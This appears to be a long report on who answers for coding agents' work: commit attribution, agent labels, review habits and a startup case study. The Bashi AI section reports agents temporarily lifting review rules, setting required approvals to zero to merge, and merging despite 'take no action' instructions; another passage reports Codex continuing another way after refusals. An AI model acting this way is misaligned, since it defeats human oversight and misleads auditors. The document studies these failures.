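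Who could have made these changes also helps in deciding whom to blame. Grigorev could have put his own checks back, but Lemkin could not have rebuilt Replit's databases, and a single engineer can't make peer review mandatory across AWS. If responsibility belongs to whoever could have limited the agent's access with reasonable effort, it falls on Grigorev in his case, on Replit in Lemkin's, and to a large extent on Amazon as an employer in the Kiro case. GitHub's users have some control, since they can turn on a sandbox or leave the prompts on, but only GitHub can decide which of these is the default.

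Treude suggests dividing responsibility by event, so that a company has a record of who started a task, who approved the plan, who carried out the change and who released it. With such a record of the December 2025 deletion, Amazon could have said whether the engineer approved it or only started the task.

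## What account records show about who acted

Git and GitHub already keep part of the record that Treude recommends. Git stores the names that somebody put on a change, and GitHub stores the accounts that opened, approved and merged it. The names and accounts normally identify the same people when people do all the work, but if a coding agent acts as its user, both can attribute the agent's actions to the developer.

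### Names in git, accounts on GitHub

Every commit has an author, who wrote the change, and a committer, who added it to the project's history. They can be different people, for instance when a maintainer applies a patch that a contributor sent by email. Git stores a name, an email address and a time for each of them, followed by a message. The message can end with "trailers", which are lines made up of a label and a value. If Dana's agent fixes a test, the commit might look like this (without the times):

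```
Author: Dana Reyes <dana@example.com>
Commit: Dana Reyes <dana@example.com>

    Fix the failing date test

    Co-Authored-By: Claude Sonnet 4.6 <noreply@anthropic.com>
```

Git doesn't check whether any of this text is true. The trailer matters mainly because GitHub displays the people it names as additional authors, as *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) explains.

For each pull request, GitHub records which account opened it, which account merged it and when it was merged. For each approval, it records the reviewer's account, the time, whether the approval still stands and which commit it applies to. These entries depend on a login, so nobody can alter them by editing a settings file on a laptop. But they establish only whose login GitHub received. If Dana's agent approves a colleague's change with Dana's login, the entry is the same as if Dana had clicked the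 button.

### Putting the agent's name on a commit

Codex normally commits under the developer's own name. *Identify Codex CLI Git Commits for an Audit Trail* (Tietze, 2026) gives a few lines for Codex's settings file that change this. They set environment variables that Codex passes to git, which then records "Codex" as the author and committer. *Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software* (Tietze, 2025) gives equivalent settings for Claude Code.

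With these settings, a developer can see in the project's history which commits the agent made, but the login stays the same. The agent still pushes with Dana's key, so GitHub records the push as Dana's, and the agent can still access everything Dana can. Dana's employer can't suspend "Codex" on GitHub, because no such account exists. Poehnelt's method also changes the login by giving the agent a second account with its own key.

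People can also put an agent's name on their own work. The blogger safnet (2025) copied the author details from a genuine Copilot commit and used them to make a commit that looked like Copilot's. The fake lacked the green "Verified" badge that GitHub displays next to a commit with a valid cryptographic signature, but in June 2025 Copilot's genuine commits lacked it too, because Copilot couldn't sign them. GitHub's cloud agent now signs its commits, so a "Copilot" commit without the badge is suspect. Signing helps less when a local agent uses Dana's signing key, because the agent's commits then carry Dana's valid signature.

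### How the main agents label their work

Agents usually list themselves as co-authors, according to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026). Less often they appear as the author, and some add a different trailer. The table shows the defaults for several agents in 2026.

| Agent | Author in git | Other label by default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Developer | Trailer naming Claude as co-author |
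| Codex on the developer's machine | Developer | None, unless the user has turned on an optional commit feature |
| Cursor in the editor or terminal | Developer | "Made with Cursor" trailer |
| Cursor's cloud agent | Cursor Agent | Trailer naming the developer as co-author |
| Copilot cloud agent | Copilot | Trailers naming the developer as co-author and linking to the session's log |

The agents that run on the developer's machine leave the developer as author. Users can remove the labels these agents add, including Anthropic's trailer for Claude Code. Users can also reword Codex's trailer, and OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* gives a person, "Jane Doe", as an example replacement.

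At least one Cursor user turned off the attribution label and still found "Cursor Agent" on commits. In the forum thread *Commit attribution opt-out ignored*, Cursor replied that the setting covers only local agents, and that cloud agents always commit under their own identity. However, a reply in another thread, *Fix auto commit ammend of cursor to match Linux kernel recommendations*, says the cloud agent's label lists Cursor as the co-author. Anyone counting Cursor's commits would have to search for both forms of attribution.

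VS Code began labeling Copilot as a co-author of commits, and TechRadar reported developers' complaints that it did so for work a person had done. Microsoft's Dmitriy Vasyura agreed that the label "should not be reporting changes that were not done by AI" and said it shouldn't appear for people who had disabled the editor's AI features. Version 1.119 turned the label off by default. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Agent or Human?* that the default changed in three consecutive releases, so a count of Copilot's commits from VS Code could rise and fall even if people's use of Copilot stayed the same.

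False labels are probably less common than missing ones. *Over-Mocked Tests* includes a manual check of 500 commits found by searching for agents' names, and all 500 appeared to be correctly classified. But the checker sees only the finished commit, which may not show who wrote it.

GitHub's release notes used to list a pull request from its cloud agent as "by @copilot". Since June 2026, they have credited the developer who asked for it "with @copilot" (GitHub's *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026)). This names both parties, as a delegation token does. On the same day, GitHub changed its search so that looking for a developer's pull requests also finds those that Copilot opened for them (GitHub's *Copilot-authored pull requests now included in author searches* (2026)). GitHub presents this as a convenience, and it is one for the developer, but a researcher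 who uses the search to count human work may now have to filter out Copilot's.

### How much agent work has no label

In one software project, an outsider can compare who is named in commit records with who did the work. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes how agents translated a proof from quantum complexity theory into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Agents generated all the code and made all 2,778 commits, but 2,314 of them (83%) name a human account as author. Of those 2,314, 324 also name an agent in a trailer, a line at the end of the commit message. The other 464 commits are under agents' own names, so only 28% of all commits reveal that an agent made them.

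In the early phase, the agents ran in the developers' terminals, used the git credentials already on the machine and added no trailers to their commits. Nobody was trying to hide the agents, and the team later set up bot identities and trailers. In a project where people wrote some of the code, those early commits would look like human work.

Public collections of pull requests have the same problem. One of the largest, AIDev, contains tens of thousands of pull requests by agents and a smaller sample by humans. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) found that at least 5% of the pull requests in the human sample contained an agent's own label. AIDev can identify Claude Code's pull requests only by the trailer, so if a developer removes it, the pull request is left out of the Claude Code group.

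One way around this would be to recognise an agent's work from its content. Horikawa and colleagues collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 projects, hid the labels and trained programs to tell agents' commits from people's. Given one random commit of each kind, the best program picked out the agent's about 86% of the time. It relied mostly on message length and the size of the change. Claude Code's typical message was 73 words long, compared with 10 for humans.

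That is much less impressive in practice, because only about 6% of the commits in the test had an agent's label. When the program flagged a commit as an agent's, it was right about a third of the time. The true figure may be somewhat higher, since some commits counted as human were probably unlabelled agent work, but it is still too weak a basis for accusing a contributor. Horikawa and colleagues describe a maintainer who closed a pull request that added 8,770 lines, calling it likely AI-generated. The contributor said that AI had only helped with autocompletion. The commits had no agent labels, so nobody could settle the argument from the record.

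### Bashi AI's review rule

Some commits carry a visible label showing that an agent was involved. GitHub has no equivalent label for an approval that an agent submits through a person's account, although companies rely on approvals to show that a second person accepted a change.

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines this problem at Bashi AI, a London startup where Adam Manji is the technical lead. The company's software reads confidential financial documents for credit funds. Prospective clients wanted to know how the company protected those documents, so it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit. SOC 2 doesn't require two people to look at each change, but Bashi AI had chosen to offer such a rule as evidence that it controlled its code. Before a change could enter the main code, an account other than its author's had to approve it and the tests had to pass.

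The engineering team has three people. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions at once. One tracked the work and carried out merges, another reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, and others wrote code. These sessions used Manji's GitHub account, and the two engineers' agents used the engineers' own accounts.

Between July 21 and October 16, 2026, the team merged 786 pull requests, of which 229 had an explicit agent label. Another 428 had no label but came from Manji's account. Manji counted these as agents' work because agent sessions opened nearly everything from that account. Where transcripts survived, they showed that a session had opened 330 of 342 pull requests. In total, Manji linked 657 pull requests, or 84%, to agents. Another 66 unlabeled pull requests came from the engineers' accounts and may also contain agents' code. An automated library updater opened the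 other 63.

GitHub enforced the review rule continuously from October 3. Over the next two weeks, the team merged 263 pull requests into the main code, excluding library updates. The table shows whose approval each one depended on.

| Account that approved | Account that opened the pull request | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's | Manji's | 185 |
| An engineer's | The other engineer's | 7 |
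| Manji's, through an agent session | An engineer's, with an agent label | 57 |
| Manji's, through an agent session | An engineer's, without a label | 14 |

The last two rows add up to 71 merges, or 27%. In 57 of them, the labels show that an agent had worked on the change, and an agent also submitted the only valid approval. An auditor looking at GitHub would see an engineer's change and the technical lead's approval.

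Manji separately checked whether GitHub had enforced the rule. To pass, a merge needed an approval of the exact merged version from an account other than the author's. The latest test run on that version to start before the merge also needed to have finished successfully by the time of the merge. All 263 merges passed, compared with 103 of 391 before the rule applied to everyone. The rule was therefore working as written, but it still couldn't show that two people had been involved.

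### Matching the transcripts to GitHub's records

Manji could tell that agents had submitted these approvals because Claude Code saves a transcript of each session, including the commands it runs. It deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so the surviving ones began on September 14. There were about 2,240 files. Manji matched them to GitHub's records as follows:

1. Search the transcripts for every command that approves or merges a pull request, including those inside scripts and loops.
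2. Look for the approval or merge on GitHub that came after each command. For a direct command, it had to follow within ten minutes. Some scripts wait for tests to finish, so they got four hours.
3. Check a random sample by hand. All 15 approvals in the sample were correct, as were 14 of the 15 merges. In the remaining case an agent had also carried out the merge, but with a later command.

From September 28, when the team began working under the rule, Manji's account approved 86 pull requests by the engineers. A session submitted each approval, in most cases by running a script that approved a change only if all its tests had passed.

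The same account merged 317 pull requests in that period. Sessions issued the command for 262, set up an automatic merge for 24 and used one-off scripts for another 24. Manji found no command for the remaining seven.

### Who decided on the 71 merges

The transcripts show who submitted each approval, but an agent can submit one on somebody's orders. Manji personally decided on some of the approvals and told a session to pass them on, and left others to sessions with instructions to review the code critically. Manji kept no list of which were which, and both kinds look the same on GitHub, so nobody can now say how many of the 71 merges went in without a human decision.

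Without transcripts from the engineers' computers, Manji couldn't tell whether agents had submitted any of the approvals for the other 192 merges. One engineer told Manji that review agents read the changes and draft the reviews, which the engineer checks before posting.

GitHub's record can also omit part of a decision that a person did make. In mid-October the same engineer approved two changes on the condition that somebody fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged through Manji's account without the fix.

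By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 merges had reached the live product. Manji expects an auditor to assume that the technical lead personally approved the merges, and plans to disclose in the company's audit documents that agents submitted the approvals.

### Agents with power over the rule

Manji's account could also change the review rule, so the agents could too. On September 25 one session extended the rule to administrators. About an hour later another session lifted it, merged nine pull requests with the help of its subagents, and restored it. On September 29 a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change, and put the number back ten seconds later. From September 30, during an emergency the team had recorded, scripts switched off enforcement for individual merges. Agents issued every change to the rule that Manji found in the transcripts.

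Agents didn't reliably follow written instructions. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests, and the team learned of it only from a routine query. By early October, Manji had written 45 standing corrections for agents, but only three were backed by a technical mechanism.

On October 14 an agent merged seven pull requests into each other's working branches (separate copies of the code) in 58 seconds, to combine them into one. Each merge changed the next pull request, so six were merged before their tests had started and with approvals given to earlier versions. This didn't break the rule, which covered only the main code and releases, and an engineer approved the combined change before it went into the main code. But GitHub's history shows the technical lead as the person who merged all seven. The speed alone doesn't identify an agent, because a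 person could have run the same loop.

### What Manji proposes to record

Manji wants teams to record who decided on a change separately from which account acted. Agents should have their own identities, and only people should hold the credentials that count for approval. Each approval should state which session submitted it and on whose decision. An agent could write such a statement itself, so Manji trusts it only if it comes through a channel that no agent can use.

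Separate accounts wouldn't be enough on GitHub, because an agent's own account could still approve changes. Manji, like Poehnelt, therefore suggests requiring approval from a code owner and listing only people as owners. Agents could still comment, push and merge, but only people could change the rules. Teams should also log every change to those rules, because GitHub's settings page shows only the current ones.

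Software security standards take a similar approach. Manji cites a draft of SLSA, a framework for protecting software from tampering, which calls for two trusted people to agree to changes on protected branches. Another framework, in-toto, provides signed statements of who performed each step. Both still need someone to issue identities that agents can't borrow.

Manji hasn't tested most of these proposals. Three days after the study ended, the agents were still using the lead's account, evidently because it was convenient, even though the lead had just documented the problem. The company planned to give the agents their own identity before its audit.

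The study covers one company with three engineers, and the period of full enforcement lasted two weeks. Manji directed the agents, managed both engineers who answered the survey, chose which incidents to record and wrote the paper with Claude's help. The code and transcripts are confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. These limits don't make the central finding doubtful, since Manji had little to gain from showing that the company's own audit evidence was weak, but the 27% can't be used to estimate how often this happens elsewhere.

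### Human initiative, or a human's account

*Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) examined who started and who approved the work in 29,585 pull requests from AIDev, each made by one of five agents. For Copilot, Cursor and Devin, an agent started at least 96% of the pull requests. For OpenAI's agent and Claude Code, a human started at least 95.6%. The paper calls the first group collaborators and the second assistants.

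The researchers count an account as an agent if GitHub classifies it as a bot, or if its name contains "bot" or the name of an agent or its maker, such as "copilot", "claude" or "openai". They count every other account as human. They treat whoever made the first commit as having started the work, and whoever merged the pull request as having approved it.

An agent that uses its owner's account therefore counts as a human. This matters for the comparison because the five agents don't all use the same kind of account. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), which also uses AIDev, reports that Copilot and Devin have bot accounts, while Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests through the developer's account. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports the same division, except that it says "most" of Cursor's pull requests, rather than all, are opened through the developer's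 account.

Whether an agent's name appears on the commits predicts the two groups almost perfectly. This holds even for Cursor, which looks like an exception because Chung and Hassan put it with the collaborators. They classify agents by the first commit, and Ghaleb found Cursor's own identity, "cursoragent", on the commits of 92.5% of its pull requests in AIDev. Suppose Dana assigns a bug to Copilot on Monday and types the same request into Claude Code on Tuesday. Dana takes the same initiative both times, but the method would credit Monday's work to an agent and Tuesday's to a human.

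Chung and Hassan report an error rate of only 0.36%, but they calculated it by comparing their labels with GitHub's account types. If Claude Code works through Dana's account, GitHub lists the account as a human user, the method also labels it human, and the comparison shows no error. They discuss this error rate and several other threats to the study's validity, but not agents working through their owners' accounts. They also compared the two groups within 34 projects that used both, and the gap was just as wide. That rules out some differences between projects as explanations for the gap, but the agents would have used the same kinds of account in every project.

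The two groups may still differ in how independently they work. A cloud agent working from an assigned issue probably carries a task further without help than a terminal agent does, and Chung and Hassan define a collaborator partly by how far it carries the work. But their data can't separate this difference from the choice of account.

The same problem affects Chung and Hassan's finding that humans almost always control merges. Accounts they classed as agents merged only 54 pull requests. A human had reviewed 33 of these first, so the bot had probably carried out a person's decision. The other 21, or 0.07% of the total, had no recorded review, and Chung and Hassan treat them as an upper limit on merges that agents decided on their own. They note that GitHub's log identifies who executed a merge, not who decided on it, a point Manji builds on. But they apply this caveat only to merges by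 bots, when it is equally true of merges by people's accounts.

At Bashi AI, sessions or their scripts carried out at least 310 of the 317 merges by Manji's account. Chung and Hassan's method would count all 317 as human unless the account's name contained one of their search terms, so 0.07% isn't an upper limit. The actual share may still have been small, since most of the pull requests they studied date from the spring and summer of 2025, when fewer developers may have let agents merge. Researchers would need session transcripts from the developers' own machines to measure it, and Claude Code would have deleted most of those within about a month.

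## How closely people check an agent's work, and whether its label matters

On the tool view, developers answer for an agent's work partly because they accept it. But people can approve a change without noticing a fault in it, or a command without really reading it.

### Defects that pass the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The researchers controlled the agent's first output for each task and planned for each person to get correct code twice, code with a silent defect twice and code with a visible failure twice. Participants had to run and pass automatic checks before submitting each task. A visible failure made the checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem, but code with a silent defect passed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

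Unsurprisingly, participants readily spotted the visible failures, since they couldn't move on until the checks passed. They fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the other 43 tasks, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect.

Most of them did try to check. One task was to work out a member's balance from a list of charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. The table shows how far people got with the silent defects.

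| What the participant did | Tasks (out of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked anything beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Got a result that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test. The biggest drop is between the first two rows, where people reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own code. In five tasks, they had evidence of the defect but didn't understand what it meant.

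More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. The six beginners fixed 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants their results. The success rate then rose from 28% to 51%, while participants' confidence barely changed. They didn't check more often in the second round, but more of their tests were relevant and they better interpreted what the tests showed.

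A visible failure may also have made people more careful, though not for long. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it may be due to chance. If the effect is real, it is a problem for anyone supervising a good agent, because visible failures will be too rare to keep them careful.

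The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, since people fixed one of them 8% of the time and another 75%. One participant said the tasks felt low stakes and that they would check more on serious work. Nobody in the experiment reviewed a human colleague's code, so the experiment can't show that people check agents less carefully than they check each other. Still, a developer's confidence is weak evidence that the code is right.

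### Approving commands without a close look

A reviewer can come back to code later, but a shell command may leave no trace in the code, so the developer's best chance to stop it is when the agent asks for permission to run it.

In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was highest, at 36%, for using the internet or outside tools. It was lowest, at 21%, for reading passwords and other sensitive files, but that is still about one developer in five who often gave little scrutiny to requests that could leak a company's keys.

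Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, developers who inspected diffs (displays of which lines changed) looked more closely at four types of action, including destructive commands.

Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. Developers of safety-critical systems also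 reported approving more freely for six of the seven types.

These are people's own reports. Approving a request quickly can be sensible if it is familiar and harmless, and Wu and colleagues treat quick approval as a habit rather than a mistake.

The number of requests is probably part of the explanation. BeyondTrust, a company that sells software for controlling access to computer systems, counted about ten requested shell commands per prompt. At that rate, a developer who types 30 prompts a day has about 300 commands to judge. However, BeyondTrust benefits if agents look hard to supervise.

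Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, just under half said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of being faster. Another had three hours to deliver some work and didn't read what the agent produced.

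Salerno and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests. This doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests from a competent agent should be approved. But approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline as much as a considered decision, so Salerno and colleagues warn toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a user's lasting preferences.

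One interviewee refused several of Codex's requests while debugging. Codex then stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach complied with the refusals.

The evidence that setting rules in advance helps is mixed. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Ting Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules the participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than approving each action or letting a language model review it. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", which returned the decision to them when the agent was about to act. Overall, people explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

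### Understanding the code afterwards

A developer who works with an agent may also end up knowing less about the code. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Some students used a coding agent that edited their files directly and showed them each edit to accept or reject. The others used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

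The students then answered 12 questions about their own code without looking at it, though some questions included short extracts. For example, they had to recognise which functions the code contained or predict what would happen if a given line changed. Finally, everyone added features to their game with only the chatbot to help.

Students with the agent finished the game faster and met more of the requirements. But they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions, conventionally a large gap, even though they could read the edits and the agent's summaries. Those who pasted in prompts or automatically accepted edits tended to understand less. With the agent, students with a weak background in web programming produced code about as accurate as stronger students' code, but they understood it less well.

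The early advantage of students who had used the agent mostly disappeared when they had to add features. They still did slightly better, apparently because they started with more complete games. Once Balepur and colleagues accounted for that, the students who had written their own code did better.

The chatbot was unusually restricted. Many chatbots will write a whole game on request, so the experiment in effect compares writing code with supervising an agent that writes it. The students also didn't know they would be asked questions. A professional who expects to maintain the code for years might read it more carefully, though many of the people Wu and colleagues surveyed don't seem to. Half agreed that they sometimes approved agent-generated code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 46% worried that they would have to answer for code they didn't fully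 understand or that no longer felt like theirs.

### Responsibility without much control

A supporter of the tool view can reply that these developers made a choice, since they could have spent longer on the review or given the agent less to do. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, but a developer who skims a change to save five minutes can fairly be expected to answer for what they missed.

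The reply is weaker when a beginner tests the code but can't interpret the result, or when an employer sets the pace. One developer told Wu and colleagues that the AI added more work than it saved, but that "we are very pressured to use it". Blaming someone in that position comes close to making them a moral crumple zone.

Dissanayake and colleagues argue that leaving the final approval to the user isn't enough to make human responsibility meaningful. Their argument supports changing how people check agents' work more than it supports excusing the user. An approval also doesn't prove that anyone checked the work closely. An engineer at Bashi AI described checking a review agent's drafts before posting them, but GitHub's record would look the same whether the check took ten minutes or ten seconds.

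Giving the agent its own name might make people check its work more carefully, by reminding them that they didn't write it themselves. It might also lead them to blame the agent instead of themselves, as supporters of the tool view fear.

### An AI tool, an AI employee and a human employee

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested both possibilities with managers in human resources and finance. Of the 1,261 managers they surveyed, 23% said their organisation already listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. About a week later, 857 of the surveyed managers took part in an experiment. The researchers excluded those who failed an attention check, which left 813.

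Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing errors, either job descriptions or budget reports. Within each field, all three groups received the same documents, and only the stated author differed. The first group read that they had drafted the documents themselves with an AI tool, the second that the drafter was "ALEX-3", an AI employee who reported to them, and the third that it was a human employee called Alex.

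Wiles and colleagues scored the reviews with a measure called F1. It combines recall, the share of the errors that a manager caught, with precision, the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A manager who caught half the errors and raised no false alarms would score 0.67.

Across all 813 managers, the AI employee label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. The average score with the AI tool label was 0.48, and the AI employee label changed it by less than 0.01. But among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their charts, the differences were substantial:

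| Outcome in this subgroup | With the AI tool label | Change with the AI employee label |
|---|---|---|
| Review score (F1) | 0.44 | Down 0.07, or about 16% |
| Asked for another review when doing so could cost them money | 50% | Up 22 points |
| Accountability that managers assigned to themselves | 51% | Down 9 points |
| Accountability that managers assigned to the AI | 19% | Up 8 points |

Managers in this subgroup reviewed the human Alex's work at least as well as the AI tool's, so the word "employee" alone doesn't explain the drop. Wiles and colleagues think the label matters only where it is believable. A manager whose company has never put software on an org chart may take "AI employee" as a figure of speech. At a company that has, ALEX-3 sounds like a worker with a job and seems responsible for its own mistakes. One manager's company has an agent called Kevin, and when something goes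 wrong, people there ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

The increase in requests for another review isn't necessarily bad. Managers who asked for one earned a bonus if they had caught fewer than half the errors and paid a penalty if they had caught most of them. Those who reviewed the documents badly were therefore often right to ask. In a real company, though, somebody else would have to do the second review.

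The study found a large effect in a small subgroup after finding none overall, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on the effect's exact size. If the 23% share also held among the 813 managers, the subgroup had only about 190 people, or about 60 for each label. Organisations that put agents on their charts also tend to be larger and are more often in technology or finance. Wiles and colleagues checked whether company size, industry or the managers' own use of AI explained the pattern, and none of them reproduced it.

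The stories differed in more than the label. The finance managers in the first group had "recently started using" their AI tool and had drafted the documents themselves with it. ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months and had done the drafting. Managers might have checked less closely because ALEX-3 had a longer record or because they hadn't produced the draft, and either could have happened without a job title.

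### How the result changes in retelling

BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* summarises a *Harvard Business Review* article by three of the paper's co-authors and a colleague. It reports that when AI "was framed as an employee, managers identified 18% fewer errors", and it includes the 9-point and 8-point shifts in accountability and the sample size of more than 1,200 managers. The summary omits that in the March draft these shifts appeared only where organisations already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, and that the average effect was close to zero. A company that has never listed an agent this way could easily think the warning applied to it.

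Other summaries include the limit. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* reports that the overall differences were statistically insignificant and that there were 813 usable responses. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* covers the paper's newest version, from July 2026, which has a new subtitle, *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*. It reports that the label made little difference to most managers and that the drop in error detection was still about 16% in the same subgroup.

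Wiles told HCAMag that companies should make accountability explicit and that every agent should be "owned by a person" who answers for what it does. This fits the version of the separate-actor view that presents an agent as a delegate much better than the version that presents it as a colleague.

### From managers to programmers

The finding about ALEX-3 may not apply to a coding agent with a GitHub login. ALEX-3 had a job title in a finance department, a name, a manager and a history with the team, while a coding agent with its own account may have only a username beside its commits. A delegation token may be visible only in a server's log. A programmer who uses the agent all day also knows who typed the request, and code comes with tests and diffs, unlike a job description. The finding could still apply to a company that gives its coding agents a mailbox and a human manager, as Microsoft's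 Entra allows.

Two experiments on code review come closer, though neither tests an agent's account. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 software engineers at Microsoft each review the same four pieces of code. For each piece, they varied whether the commit message disclosed AI use and whether the author was a junior or a very senior engineer.

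The AI disclosure had no detectable effect on how reviewers rated the code or its author, or on how many comments they left. But they rated the same code higher when a senior engineer had supposedly written it. Nearly all the participants used AI to write code themselves, which may be why the disclosure didn't bother them. Some may also have missed it, and the researchers didn't check whether each person had noticed.

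The disclosure still named a human as the author, so it described AI as a tool. Butler and colleagues contrast this with a study by Huang and colleagues, from before large language models, in which reviewers rejected patches they believed a machine had produced by itself more often than patches with a human's name on them. If that still holds, naming an agent as the author could make programmers stricter, the opposite of what happened to Wiles's subgroup. But programmers' attitudes to machine-written code have probably changed a lot since then.

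In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. Humans had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some sections as the work of a fictional AI tool, CodeForgeAI, and showed the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Each section carried the label for only some participants.

Participants looked at a section for longer when it had the label. For one 25-line section, the difference was about 15 seconds, or 60%. But their eyes moved across the code in steps of about the same length, which suggests they weren't reading it in finer detail. Several believed they had been more thorough. The researchers didn't measure whether anyone found more faults, so it's unclear whether the extra time was useful.

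Fourteen of the 32 used the prompt in their review, either to find out what the code was for or to check whether it did what somebody had asked. A separate account wouldn't by itself give them the prompt.

These experiments don't show whether programmers would find more defects in a pull request from "Dana's agent" than in the same one from Dana. They therefore don't justify adopting separate accounts for agents in the hope that people will review more carefully, or rejecting them for fear that people will stop doing so. A company can have other reasons to want them, such as limiting the agent's access.

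### Adding a human partner

Letting a second person watch can also change how people use AI. *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2026) compared three arrangements with 20 students. In one, each student worked alone with an AI assistant. In the other two, students worked in pairs in a shared editor, either with one AI that addressed them both or with a separate AI for each.

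Students relied significantly less on AI-generated code when they had a human partner. The effect was strongest when the pair shared one AI, and these students also felt more responsible for understanding its suggestions before using them. Some said that they were encouraged to use the AI more responsibly because their partner could see how they used it.

This was a small study of students, and the researchers describe the AI as "not fully agentic". The AI gave hints and avoided revealing whole solutions too early, while a coding agent would probably have finished the exercise before the partners had discussed it. The study measured how people felt and how much AI code they used, not how many faults they would have caught.

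Still, two students working with an AI are closer to pair programming than most products sold under that name. If one student accepts code they don't understand, the other can ask them to explain it. But this takes a second person's time, which is a serious drawback if the reason for using an agent is to save time. A quicker substitute is to let a colleague see the exchange afterwards. GitHub does this by linking its cloud agent's commits to the session log, although the colleague still has to open the log and read it.
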